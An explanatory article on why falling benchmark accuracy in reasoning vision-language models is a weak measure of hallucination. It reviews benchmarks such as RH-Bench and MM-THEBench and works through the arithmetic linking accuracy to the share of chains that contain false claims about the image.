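# Accuracy drops and hallucination in reasoning vision-language models: why one is a weak sign of the other, and what to measure instead

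## What do accuracy, hallucination and image dependence mean here?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text, usually a question, and replies in text. A reasoning vision-language model writes out its working, called the reasoning chain, before giving a final answer. Researchers test these models on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) and report accuracy, the share of final answers that are correct. A model hallucinates when it describes things that the image does not contain. Hallucination is a common explanation for accuracy drops that occur after a model has learned to reason or when its chains get longer, and sometimes it is the correct one. But accuracy is measured only on final answers, while hallucination can occur in any statement about the image, so accuracy can fall without any new false statements about the image or rise even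 as they become more frequent.

### From image to answer

Many models in this literature are derived from Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes three parts: a vision encoder, a small connecting network (the "merger") and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into squares 14 pixels on a side and turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers. The merger joins the vectors of four neighbouring squares and projects the result to the length of the vectors that represent pieces of text, producing one visual token. The formula in *VTCBench* (2025) gives 1,024 visual tokens for an 896 × 896 pixel image in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in its successor, Qwen3-VL, which uses larger squares. The visual tokens then enter the language model's context like any other token (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

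From there the language model writes one token at a time, computing each from the visual tokens, the question and its own text so far. The visual tokens stay in the context to the end, so the tenth sentence of a chain can draw on the picture or on the previous nine sentences, and the architecture doesn't fix how much it draws on each. Alibaba released Qwen3-VL in separate "thinking" and "non-thinking" versions. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained the thinking version by fine-tuning it on long chains, having it imitate stronger models and finally applying reinforcement learning.

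That last stage usually includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes several chains for the same question, a rule compares each final answer with the reference answer, and training makes the successful chains more likely. *HopChain* (2026) sets the reward to 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. *ASTERISM* (2026) traces the name RLVR to Tülu 3, a text-only language model project, and a standard algorithm, GRPO, to DeepSeekMath. GRPO takes each chain's reward, subtracts the mean reward for the question's group of chains, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two chains out of eight end correctly, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct chain gets about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58.

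Every token in a chain gets the same number. If a correct chain contains the sentence "the mug is red" and the mug is blue, training reinforces that sentence along with the rest. If an incorrect chain read the whole picture accurately and then slipped in the arithmetic, training pushes its accurate sentences down too. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) names this as a key limitation of RLVR, because one reward at the end makes a local error of perception hard to correct. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) objects that the model still earns its reward for correct answers with incomplete or contradictory reasoning behind them. None of this proves that RLVR increases hallucination. A misreading often does lead to a wrong answer, and then the reward penalises it at one remove. (Developers also often add rewards from preference models, as *ASTERISM*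 notes.)

### True of the image, dependent on the image

A photograph of a kitchen shows a yellow banana on the counter, a wall clock at ten past four, and a note taped to the closed oven that reads "bread out at 4:30".

A hallucination is a statement about the image that the image does not support, even if the final answer is right. For example, "There is a cat on the chair" is a hallucination if the chair is empty. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates captions that mention objects the image rules out from those that mention objects it cannot confirm. "There is a rye loaf in the oven" is the second kind if the image shows the oven with its door shut. A reasoning chain is visually faithful if its statements about the image are true.

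Image dependence is the extent to which a model's output would change if the image changed. Measuring it requires editing, swapping or removing the image and running the model again. The altered copy of the test item is called a counterfactual input.

Now suppose the model correctly writes "the banana is yellow". Nearly every banana in the training text is yellow too, so the model may write this about any banana. A model's language prior is what it would predict from text and training alone, without the image. If an experimenter recolours the banana green and the model still writes the same sentence, then the original sentence was a lucky guess, because it was true of the image but did not depend on the banana's colour.

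The model might also write "the clock shows 2:20" because it mistook the hour hand for the minute hand. This is a hallucination because it is false. But if the experimenter changes the clock to ten past five, the model writes "2:25" instead, so the sentence depends closely on the image even though it is wrong both times. A check for truth would therefore reject the clock sentence and accept the banana sentence, while a check for image dependence would accept the clock sentence and reject the banana sentence.

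In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) report a real case similar to the banana example. They blacked out or replaced a baseball glove in a photograph and asked whether a glove was present, and the model kept answering yes. Before the edit, that answer would have scored as correct. The model's answer after the edit may still have depended on the image, because the rest of the scene can suggest a glove, so it helps to specify which part of the picture an answer depends on.

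*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of error that roughly match these cases. A "language hallucination" is a conclusion that a model draws without relevant visual input, and a "visual illusion" is a misreading of the image. One item swaps Delaware and Arizona on a map of the United States. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of that year, still gave the answer that fits the real map, which the paper classes as language hallucination. The clock sentence would be a visual illusion. We can't give the banana sentence either label until someone edits the banana in the image.

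The field has no settled vocabulary. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) uses "visual faithfulness" in the sense given above. *VFaith* (Yu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for something nearer to image dependence. It edits the visual detail that decides the answer and tests whether the model's answer changes to match. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also requires that the written reasoning reflect the process that produced the answer. "Grounding" can mean any of these, and in the Qwen reports it often means drawing a box around the right object.

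### Perception steps and inference steps

Only some sentences in a chain make a claim about the picture. Uppaal and colleagues print a chain about a diagram of two solutions, where the question is which one has more solute. In paraphrase, with the kind of step after each sentence:

1. To answer, compare the number of particles in each solution. (inference)
2. Solution A has five particles. (perception)
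3. Solution B has four particles. (perception)
4. A has more than B, so the answer is A. (inference)

A perception step is a sentence that states what the image shows, and an inference step is one that draws a conclusion from earlier sentences. Visual faithfulness applies only to perception steps. Sentence 4 can be valid or invalid, but it adds no claim about the diagram beyond those in sentences 2 and 3. Sentence 1 is a plan, but it is labeled an inference because the scheme has only two labels.

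The completed annotation for this chain records two perception steps, one of them false. Whether the answer is still correct depends on which count is false and what the true count is. If the count for B is false and B actually holds three particles, the answer, A, is still correct. If B actually holds six, the answer is wrong, even though sentence 4 follows from the two sentences before it.

In a sample of 300 chains from a 7-billion-parameter model, the average chain had 5.7 steps, and two human annotators counted an average of 3.2 and 3.4 perception steps, which are claims about the image. Such claims therefore made up more than half of the average chain, at least on these mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Uppaal and colleagues call the share of these claims that are false the unfaithful perception rate. The rate depends on how strict the judge is. Under their evaluation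 prompt, a sentence is unfaithful if it misrepresents or contradicts the image, but their prompt for triggering corrections allows minor or irrelevant visual errors. A chain that gets the colour of a background mug wrong could therefore fail under the first prompt and pass under the second.

### Four combinations

In the kitchen example, the question is whether it is time to take the bread out. The clock shows 4:10 and the note reads 4:30, so the correct answer is "not yet".

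| | No hallucination in the chain | Hallucination in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | The clock shows 4:10. The note reads 4:30. Not yet. | The clock shows 2:20. The note reads 4:30. Not yet. |
| **Answer wrong** | The clock shows 4:10. The note reads 4:30. 4:10 is later than 4:30, so take it out. | The clock shows 4:10. The note reads 4:00. Take it out. |

Accuracy is the share of responses in the top row, and the share of chains with a hallucination is the total for the right-hand column. If a model switches from the top-left response to the bottom-left one, its accuracy falls even though it has invented nothing. The top-right case happens easily when a question has few possible answers. Here, any misreading of the clock as a time before 4:30 still produces "not yet". Uppaal and colleagues found real examples of both the top-right and bottom-left cases in the output of ThinkLite-VL,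 a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-VL.

### The answer can bypass the chain

The model computes the tokens of the final answer from the whole context, including the image and question, so it can get the answer directly from those instead of from the chain. The chain is then only a justification written before the answer. Uppaal and colleagues give this as one reason why a correct answer does not guarantee that the steps before it are sound.

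Liu and colleagues tested part of this idea on DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that can call a zoom tool partway through a reasoning chain to get an enlarged crop of the image. Accuracy barely changed when they replaced the crops with crops of the wrong region, but it changed much more when they instead put small mistakes in the written text. They attribute this to a reward for using the zoom tool that doesn't check whether the crop shows anything useful. The models could do without correct crops, but they still had the full image and may have read the detail from there, so the experiment doesn't show that they could do without the image.

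But the written text often does steer the answer. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) started the reasoning chains of ten open models with one false sentence about the image, such as the wrong colour for a bathroom wall. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly without interference. On everyday scenes, 94% of the answers stayed correct after a neutral opening sentence. After the false sentence, only 50% were correct, and 46% matched what the false sentence implied. The share still correct ranged from 84% for Gemma-4-26B to 16% for ERNIE-4.5-VL. On mathematics problems shown as images, the average was higher, at 78%. Because the researchers wrote the false sentence and put it at the start, a model's own mistake in mid-chain may affect the answer more or less strongly.

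When a reasoning chain includes a false statement about the image but the final answer is correct, the text alone does not show whether the model used that statement to reach the answer.

### Earlier tests

The older measures of hallucination date from when models wrote captions or one-word answers. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, which compares the objects a caption mentions with human annotations of the image, over 80 kinds of object. One version of the score is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, and the other is the share of captions that contain a hallucinated object. If a caption mentions a woman, a cell phone and a bench, but the image has no bench, it scores one third on the first version and counts as a failure on the second. Even in these older models, caption quality and hallucination could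 rise together. Using reinforcement learning to optimise one captioning model for CIDEr, a standard measure of caption quality, raised its CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

CHAIR scores depend on how the prompt is worded. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found that the share of LLaVA's captions with a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% to 62.7% when they asked for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption". Their alternative, POPE, consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about absent objects. They chose the absent objects at random, by how common they are, or by how often they appear alongside objects in the image. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) gives the example of asking about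 a refrigerator when the image shows a kitchen. POPE accuracy falls both when the model hallucinates an object (a wrong "yes") and when it misses one (a wrong "no"), but later work such as *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes higher accuracy to mean fewer hallucinations.

The other approach uses paired images. Guan and colleagues built HallusionBench from 1,129 questions about 346 images, many of them edited by hand to change the correct answer. The MMVP benchmark, from *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), has 150 pairs of images that look different to people but nearly identical to CLIP, a widely used vision encoder. A typical question is whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both images in the pair, so guessing from the language prior helps much less. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions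 correctly. Uppaal and colleagues later ran both benchmarks on reasoning models. Accuracy still depends only on the final choice, and the sentences before it need a separate judge.

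## Why is a fall in accuracy read as hallucination?

For some questions, a wrong answer is itself a hallucination. If a POPE question asks about a chair that isn't in the image, the answer "yes" is a false statement about the image, and we can tell without reading the reasoning chain. Suppose a model wrongly answers "yes" to 50 of 1,000 POPE questions before reasoning training and to 100 afterwards, with no other change in its answers. Its accuracy has dropped by five points, and it has made 50 more false claims about what the images contain.

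Questions about colours, counts and positions work in much the same way. If a photograph shows four people and the model answers "three", the answer misdescribes the photograph. A person can answer most of these questions just by looking, and researchers call a set of them a perception benchmark.

Accuracy is also easier to measure than hallucination. A script can compare thousands of final answers with a key in seconds, while checking every sentence of every reasoning chain takes a person or a second model that can see the image. Researchers had reason to expect more hallucination from longer chains even before measuring it, because the model generates each new sentence from a context that contains more and more of its own text. So when accuracy on a perception benchmark falls, they already have hallucination in mind as the explanation.

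The argument weakens when questions require more than looking at the image. To tell whether it is time to take the bread out, a model has to read a clock, read a note and compare the two, and a mistake in any of these steps can make the answer wrong.

### Eight reasoning models and their base

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) made the case in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (This is a different Liu from the one whose team swapped the zoomed crops.) They compared eight reasoning models of 3 or 7 billion parameters, all trained from Qwen2.5-VL, with Qwen2.5-VL itself on five perception benchmarks: MMVP, MMEval-Pro, VMCBench, Bingo and MMHAL. The reasoning models scored lower at both sizes. They also compared training recipes on four perception benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL scored highest, followed by models trained with reinforcement learning alone, and then by models that had first learned to imitate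 written reasoning chains through supervised fine-tuning.

In their caption for these scores, a higher score means less hallucination, so any drop in accuracy is labelled as a rise in hallucination. Their summary then reports "a consistent drop in accuracy and rise in hallucination rates", but on the multiple-choice benchmarks, at least, both phrases describe the same fall in scores.

Liu and colleagues did examine some reasoning chains. In one, the reasoning model counts three people where the image shows four. In another, it starts from what the image shows, then relies increasingly on its language prior and reaches a wrong answer that the base model avoids. The false words, marked in red, are hallucinations by any common definition. But Liu and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate two patterns, so they show that reasoning models make such errors, but not how often.

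### Longer and shorter chains

A reasoning model and its base differ in training data, in reward and in how much they write. To isolate the last of these, Liu and colleagues varied the length of the chain within single models, in three ways:

- Token budget forcing caps the number of tokens the model may spend on its chain.
- Test-time scaling halts the model partway, under a limit of 4,096 tokens, and appends the word "Wait" so that it carries on.
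- Latent state steering works inside the network. The researchers sorted a model's responses into long and short chains, averaged its hidden states (the vectors it computes at each layer) over each group, and subtracted the short average from the long one. Adding a small multiple of the difference to the hidden states lengthens the chain, and subtracting it shortens the chain.

They tried these on five models and six benchmarks. As chains got longer, accuracy usually rose and then fell. Scores on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with pictures, were better with longer chains, while MMHAL scores peaked at short or moderate lengths. So "more thinking, less seeing" holds only past a certain length, which depends on the task.

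The general explanation doesn't easily account for one condition. When models were made to keep the format of reasoning but write nothing of substance in it, accuracy dropped on perception benchmarks as well as reasoning ones. If every such drop is a rise in hallucination, then these models hallucinate more both when they write too much before the answer and when they write nothing of substance. That is possible, since the answer itself can be false. But a chain with no content can't lead a model away from the image, so something else must explain the drop when the chain is empty, and it might also contribute to the drop when the chain is too long.

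The steering method also has a weakness. A model's long chains may come from different questions than its short chains, probably harder ones. The difference between the two groups' averages may therefore reflect question difficulty as well as chain length.

To explain the falls, Liu and colleagues examined attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model computes the next one. The reasoning model gave less weight to the visual tokens than the base model did, especially in the deeper layers, and more to the instruction tokens. When they steered a model into longer chains, its attention to the image shrank further. In their example, the model is asked whether the picture shows a grey wall. It correctly finds the wall at normal length, but in the longer chain its attention moves from the image towards the end of the user's instruction. Attention measurements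 are a different kind of evidence from benchmark scores, although researchers dispute whether low attention to the image means that a model isn't using it.

### How RH-Bench scores an answer

Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark, RH-Bench, to measure both reasoning and hallucination. It has 500 reasoning items from MathVision, MathVista, MMMU and ScienceQA, and 500 perception items from MMHAL, MMVP, HallusionBench and VMCBench. Both halves contain multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

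For a multiple-choice item, the scorer checks the chosen option against the key. For an open-ended perception item, OpenAI's GPT-4o compares the response with the reference answer and scores it from 0 to 6. A response that scores below 3 counts as a hallucination. The researchers checked the reference answers by hand.

If the kitchen question were multiple-choice, the chain that misreads the clock but ends in "not yet" would get full credit, while the chain that only gets the comparison backwards would be marked wrong. A perception benchmark would count that wrong answer as hallucination. The open-ended rule comes closer to measuring hallucination because a grader reads the written response. But the grader still compares it with the correct answer, and a response can score below 3 because it is incomplete or draws a bad conclusion.

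Here are the results for the six 7-billion-parameter models and the best of the three smaller ones. "SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning and "RL" for reinforcement learning. The last column gives RH-AUC, a summary score.

| Model | Training | Perception accuracy (%) | Average length on perception items | Reasoning accuracy (%) | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-R1-3B | RL | 52.8 | 131.2 | 45.6 | 0.53 |
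| R1-OneVision-7B | SFT+RL | 55.7 | 162.9 | 44.2 | 0.46 |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | SFT+RL | 59.2 | 187.7 | 48.9 | 0.54 |
| MM-R1-7B | RL | 60.3 | 139.6 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| MM-Eureka-7B | RL | 62.0 | 139.6 | 54.0 | 0.55 |
| Ocean-R1-7B | RL | 62.3 | 90.4 | 51.8 | 0.63 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | RL | 63.3 | 110.4 | 50.4 | 0.52 |

Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the two with the longest responses have the lowest perception accuracy and the two with the shortest have the highest, as the hypothesis predicts. But the two with the longest responses are also the only ones of the six with supervised fine-tuning, so the effect of length can't be separated from that of the training recipe. In one of the paper's examples, OpenVLThinker reasons at length and wrongly concludes that a shoe is already tied, while Ocean-R1 gets it right in fewer words. The table has no row for the base model, Qwen2.5-VL, so the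 comparison between it and the reasoning models has to come from the charts.

### One number for a whole curve

The argument for RH-AUC is that a model may reason best at one chain length and perceive best at another, so its score at a single length can mislead. The measure therefore uses several lengths. For each length T, let R be the model's accuracy on the reasoning items and H its "performance on hallucination", for which RH-Bench uses accuracy on the perception items. Rescale both so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1, sort the pairs by R, and take the area under the curve that joins them:

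RH-AUC = Σ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) × (Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ) / 2

Suppose three chain lengths give the rescaled pairs (0, 1), (0.5, 0.8) and (1, 0). The area between the first and second pairs is 0.5 × (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.45, and the area between the second and third is 0.5 × (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.20. The RH-AUC is their sum, 0.65.

The score depends heavily on whether each model is rescaled using its own lowest and highest values or all models share one scale. The definition doesn't specify which, only that the rescaling makes models comparable. The results suggest that each model has its own scale. ThinkLite-VL-7B beats Ocean-R1-3B by 10.5 points on perception and 4.8 on reasoning, so it would probably score clearly higher on a shared scale, but it gets 0.52 against Ocean-R1-3B's 0.53.

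Rescaling each model's scores separately hides the size of a fall in accuracy. For example, two models' reasoning accuracy might climb from 40% to 45% to 50% as their chains lengthen, while perception accuracy falls two points in the first model (62% to 61.6% to 60%) and twenty in the second (62% to 58% to 42%). After rescaling, both sets of perception scores become 1, 0.8 and 0, and both models get the same score, 0.65.

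Opposite relationships between reasoning and perception can also give the same area. As reasoning rises from 0 to 1, the area is 0.5 whether perception falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 or rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. Most of the scores in the table lie within a tenth of that value. RH-AUC describes the shape of a trade-off and can't serve as a hallucination rate. It also doesn't add an independent measurement, because H is accuracy on the perception items.

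### Stopping the chain early

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, asked what kind of error caused the wrong answers. They tested three reasoning models, R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1. They let each model reason without steering it towards a longer or shorter chain, then cut the chain at a comma, full stop or line break and prompted the model to answer at once. This gives the accuracy at each stage of the same chain, from no reasoning to the full text.

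The early part of the reasoning chain raised accuracy on all four benchmarks. Accuracy then levelled off and began to fall. On HallusionBench and MMStar, whose questions need the image, it ended more than 2 points below its peak, which cancelled nearly all of the gain from reasoning.

They then gave GPT-5 each of Vision-R1's wrong answers, along with the image, question, correct answer and full reasoning chain, and asked for the main type of error. GPT-5 attributed 55.23% of the errors to perception, which covers misread charts, miscounts and invented details, and 33.05% to logic. Most of the rest were gaps in knowledge. In a human check of 500 failures, fewer than 4% involved more than one type of error.

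This count is the best support either paper offers for treating wrong answers as hallucinations, since the model misread the image in more than half of the failures. But in about a third, it apparently read the image correctly and went wrong afterwards. The shares also describe all the failures, not just the ones that late reasoning added. If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, about 22 of its 40 errors are perceptual and 13 are logical. A 2-point decline from the peak is a net loss of two correct answers, and we can't tell from these totals which type of error accounts for it.

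Tian and colleagues ask which failures an earlier stop would have avoided. They call an error recoverable if the model gives the right answer at any earlier point in its chain, and they report that 32.35% of the perception errors may be recoverable. They acknowledge that this measure is loose, because a model with many chances to answer will sometimes pick the right option by luck. With a single stopping point, the share of recoverable errors was 4.5% at one fifth of the chain, 5.1% at two fifths, 8.8% at three fifths and 7.6% at four fifths. For the model with 40 errors, 8.8% is between three and four questions. To find the net gain from stopping there, one would have to subtract the questions that the model gets wrong at that point but right by the end.

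They also tested perception in a way that doesn't depend on the benchmark's question. GPT-5 wrote short claims about each image, half true and half false, without seeing the question. The researchers inserted a claim at different points in the reasoning chain and had the model judge it, yes or no. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's judgments became less accurate the later the claim appeared, falling close to the 50% expected from guessing. A human check found about 97% of the labels correct, so bad labels can't explain a decline of that size. The claim may confuse the model because it interrupts an unrelated argument, rather than because of poor perception, and perhaps more so when the argument is long. Even so, this test comes much closer to measuring perception than a benchmark score does. But it measures whether the model can still check a statement against the image, and a model that has lost this ability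 may or may not write false statements of its own.

Tian and colleagues call the decline "visual forgetting". Like Liu's team, they found that attention to the image fell as the chain grew, though they warn that attention does not directly show whether a model makes good use of what it attends to. They also found that showing the image again at four points in the chain raised accuracy about 1.5 points above ordinary reasoning, and that inserting a sentence such as "I have to look back" helped somewhat less. If showing the image again improves the answers, the model was probably missing something in it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between length and accuracy, but the experiment still measured accuracy, not hallucination.

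A rise in accuracy is likewise read as better use of the image. Their training method, VAPO, rewards a model for judging the inserted claims correctly as well as for reaching the right answer. On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, it brought average accuracy on six benchmarks to 68.8%, against 64.9% for ordinary GRPO and 61.8% for the untrained model. They take the improvement over GRPO as a sign that models other than Qwen2.5-VL may suffer from visual forgetting too. The extra reward may well have improved the model's use of the image, but the benchmark scores alone don't show that.

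### The objection

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) explicitly criticize this practice in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*. They observe that in benchmark studies "accuracy degradation is treated as an implicit indicator of model hallucination", and they name two examples, Liu's paper and the mathematical-diagram benchmark MathVerse.

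Their reason is that a model can hallucinate and still answer correctly. They give an example in which a model trained with reinforcement learning is given the image, writes a muddled chain of reasoning and gets the answer wrong. Without the image, the same model works from the wording of the question and gets it right. In their experiments, models even became more accurate after training on blank or mismatched images. *MM-THEBench* (2026), which examines the reasoning chains, likewise reports answers that are correct by coincidence after small perceptual errors.

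Zhang and colleagues object to the measure, not the hypothesis. They cite Liu's paper for the idea that models rely more on their own text as chains grow longer. Their objection also applies to *AV-Reasoner* (2025), which they don't mention. That paper, on questions about video with sound, compared a model's accuracy with and without written reasoning on four sets of hallucination questions. Accuracy was lower with reasoning on all four, by 0.35 to 10 points, and the paper presents this as evidence that explicit thinking may increase hallucination. A few months later, *Learning to Think Fast and Slow for Visual Language Models* (2025) treated the higher risk of hallucinated answers from longer chains as already known.

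Liu and colleagues have a partial answer. They took their hallucination scores from perception items rather than mathematics problems, and a wrong answer to a perception item is often a false statement about the image. Their attention analysis and annotated chains support the same conclusion as the scores. They acknowledge that every model they tested is derived from Qwen2.5-VL, and that they drew their conclusions about training data by comparing published models, without retraining any to establish cause.

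None of that includes a count of false statements in the reasoning models' and base model's chains. Without one, their estimate of hallucination could be too high or too low. Some of the lost points may come from errors in inference or in choosing an option, which would make the estimate too high. But a base model that replies "three" makes one claim about the picture, while a reasoning model may make half a dozen before giving the same answer. RH-Bench's multiple-choice format scores only the last claim, so the estimate could miss false ones made earlier.

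Counting kinds of error separately can show that a fall in accuracy did not come from worse perception. *HalluWorld* (2026) did this for two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, with and without extended thinking. Its perceptual questions can be answered by reading the supplied context carefully, so the results may not carry over to photographs. With thinking, the perceptual error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.1% for Sonnet and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Opus. The error rate on causal questions, which require working out what would happen next, rose from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. On a test with equal numbers of the two kinds of question, both models would be less accurate with thinking, even though they made fewer perceptual errors.

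## How much can a change in accuracy say about hallucination?

A model's accuracy depends on how often it hallucinates, how often it is right when it hallucinates, and how often it is right when it doesn't. Any of these can change when a model learns to reason or writes longer reasoning chains, and a benchmark score combines them into one number.

### One number, three unknowns

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and hallucinates in its reasoning chains for 200 of them. It gets 80 of those 200 questions right and 560 of the other 800, so its accuracy is (80 + 560) / 1,000, or 64%.

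In general, let h be the share of chains with a hallucination, a₀ the accuracy on chains without one and a₁ the accuracy on chains with one. Every chain belongs to one group or the other, so the overall accuracy A is

A = (1 − h) × a₀ + h × a₁

This equation is only a way of counting, so it holds for any model and any definition of hallucination. Scoring only final answers gives A but none of the terms on the right-hand side. A model with 64% accuracy might never hallucinate, or it might hallucinate in every reasoning chain and still answer correctly 64% of the time.

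Comparing two accuracies doesn't solve the problem, because all three unknowns may differ between them. Imagine that a lab trains the model above further, using two different recipes:

| Invented model | h | a₀ | a₁ | Accuracy | h inferred from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 70% | 40% | 64.0% | 20% |
| Recipe 1 | 15% | 62% | 40% | 58.7% | 37.7% |
| Recipe 2 | 30% | 70% | 55% | 65.5% | 15% |

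Recipe 1 reduces hallucination but lowers accuracy. The drop in hallucination alone would have raised accuracy by 1.5 points, but a smaller share of the model's hallucination-free chains now reach the right answer (because of arithmetic errors, for example), which lowers accuracy by 6.8 points. Recipe 2 increases hallucination but raises accuracy. The extra hallucination alone would have lowered accuracy by 3 points, but a larger share of the chains that contain a hallucination now reach the right answer anyway, which raises accuracy by 4.5 points.

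The last column gives the h we would calculate from the equation if we assumed that a₀ and a₁ had stayed at 70% and 40%. We would report that hallucination had nearly doubled for recipe 1, when it had fallen by a quarter, and that it had fallen for recipe 2, when it had risen by half.

Something like recipe 2 happens in practice. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that label a picture with text as harmful or benign and write a rationale for the label. They split each rationale into single visual facts and checked each one against the image. They compared plain step-by-step reasoning with more elaborate methods on four datasets and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. In 41 of the 56 comparisons, the more elaborate method had higher accuracy but a lower share of supported facts. The accuracy gain was under one percentage point in ten of these, but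 others were large. On one dataset, the MIND method raised the larger model's accuracy from 69.3% to 76.0% and lowered its share of supported facts from 80.6% to 69.3%.

### Counting hallucinations in the chain

Estimating h, a₀ and a₁ requires examining the chains. *MM-THEBench*, from Tsinghua University and Siemens, does this for 1,340 questions from eight existing datasets. The material includes mathematics problems, charts and screenshots, as well as videos for 119 of the questions.

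The benchmark divides hallucinations into three categories, with 17 subcategories. Knowledge hallucinations are invented or misremembered facts. Perception hallucinations are failures to read the input correctly, such as miscounting or reporting an object that isn't there. Reasoning hallucinations are invalid deductions or unsupported steps, so an arithmetic slip counts as one even though it makes no false claim about the image. Only the perception category comes close to hallucination in the narrower sense.

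Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the reasoning steps that each question requires, and human annotators corrected them in about 120 hours. The researchers checked a tenth of each annotator's output and discarded that annotator's entire output if more than 30% of the sample failed. Gemini then turned the steps into a rubric of about six yes/no items per question. One item is whether the model correctly counts the capybaras on an adult's left. The researchers added three general items to every rubric, including one on whether the reasoning chain uses the image accurately.

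A text-only model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether a chain satisfies each item and, for each failed item, whether a hallucination caused the failure. The judge is not given the image, so it can only compare the chain with the written reference steps. It also checks for hallucinations only where an item has failed, so a false remark about a background object may go uncounted. Because it is given the correct answer, it may grade a chain more harshly when the chain's final answer is wrong, which would exaggerate the link between hallucination and error. The researchers compared 300 of its judgements with those of human experts and report small deviations.

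The researchers tested 14 reasoning models from 2025, ranging from the small MiniCPM-4.5V to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen3-VL-235B. OpenAI and Google hide their models' reasoning chains, so the researchers asked GPT-5, o3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 to write out step-by-step reasoning in their replies. This written reasoning may differ from the hidden chain. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference steps, so the researchers treat its results mainly as a check on the annotation.

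Fewer than 15% of the chains with a correct final answer contained a hallucination, compared with more than 30% of those with a wrong one. A wrong answer is therefore evidence of a hallucination, on this broad definition. The length of the chain is much weaker evidence. In the five models with reported correlations, the correlation between relative length and hallucination was 0.05 to 0.12 for perception and 0.05 to 0.23 for reasoning. Even at 0.23, length accounts for only about 5% of the variation.

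Perception hallucinations were the most common kind, and in GLM-4.1V-Thinking they made up about half of the total hallucination score, with spatial errors in the lead. But they did less damage to the answer than reasoning hallucinations. For eight models, the researchers tested whether the two kinds were equally likely to accompany a wrong answer:

| Model | Wrong answers with perception hallucinations (%) | Wrong answers with reasoning hallucinations (%) | Significant at 5%? |
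|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 60.8 | 65.1 | No |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 60.7 | 81.3 | Yes |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54.6 | 73.8 | No |
| GLM-4.5V | 55.6 | 79.4 | Yes |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 48.5 | 80.0 | Yes |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 64.9 | 83.3 | Yes |
| Doubao-seed-1.6 | 59.1 | 68.8 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 59.4 | 85.2 | Yes |

All eight differences are in the same direction, though InternVL3.5-8B's narrowly misses significance. These figures don't support the stronger claim in the paper's introduction that perception hallucinations "rarely lead to wrong answers". Qwen3-VL-235B had the lowest error rate with perception hallucinations, but that rate was still 48.5%, compared with about 29% across all image questions. Its perception hallucinations are associated with wrong answers, but less closely than its reasoning hallucinations are.

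If h counts only perception hallucinations, the table also puts a₁ at roughly 35% to 52%, depending on the model. The 40% and 55% in the invented cases are in or near that range. Because a₁ varies this much, a value from one model may not hold for another. The figures don't establish that the hallucinations caused the errors, because a cluttered diagram could make both a misreading and a bad deduction more likely.

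### What a ten-point fall implies

Suppose that 12% of a model's correct answers and 35% of its wrong ones have a hallucination in the chain. These rates are illustrative, but they fit the limits that *MM-THEBench* reports. At 60% accuracy, the share of all chains with a hallucination is

0.60 × 12% + 0.40 × 35% = 21.2%

If accuracy falls to 50% and the two rates stay fixed, the share becomes 0.50 × 12% + 0.50 × 35% = 23.5%. The ten-point fall in accuracy therefore raises the share by only 2.3 points. On 1,000 questions, that is 100 more wrong answers and 23 more chains with a hallucination.

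For the same model and the same fall in accuracy, a different assumption gives a very different result. At 60% accuracy, the same rates put a₀ at about 67% and a₁ at about 34%. If those two stay fixed instead, hallucination has to rise by about 30 points, from 21.2% to 51.5% of chains, to bring accuracy down to 50%.

The 2.3-point estimate assumes that the additional wrong answers resemble the model's earlier ones, many of which did not stem from hallucination. The 30-point estimate assumes that only increased hallucination lowered accuracy, as does anyone who attributes an entire accuracy drop to hallucination. The true change may lie outside this range because training can alter all of these rates, and with recipe 1 hallucination fell.

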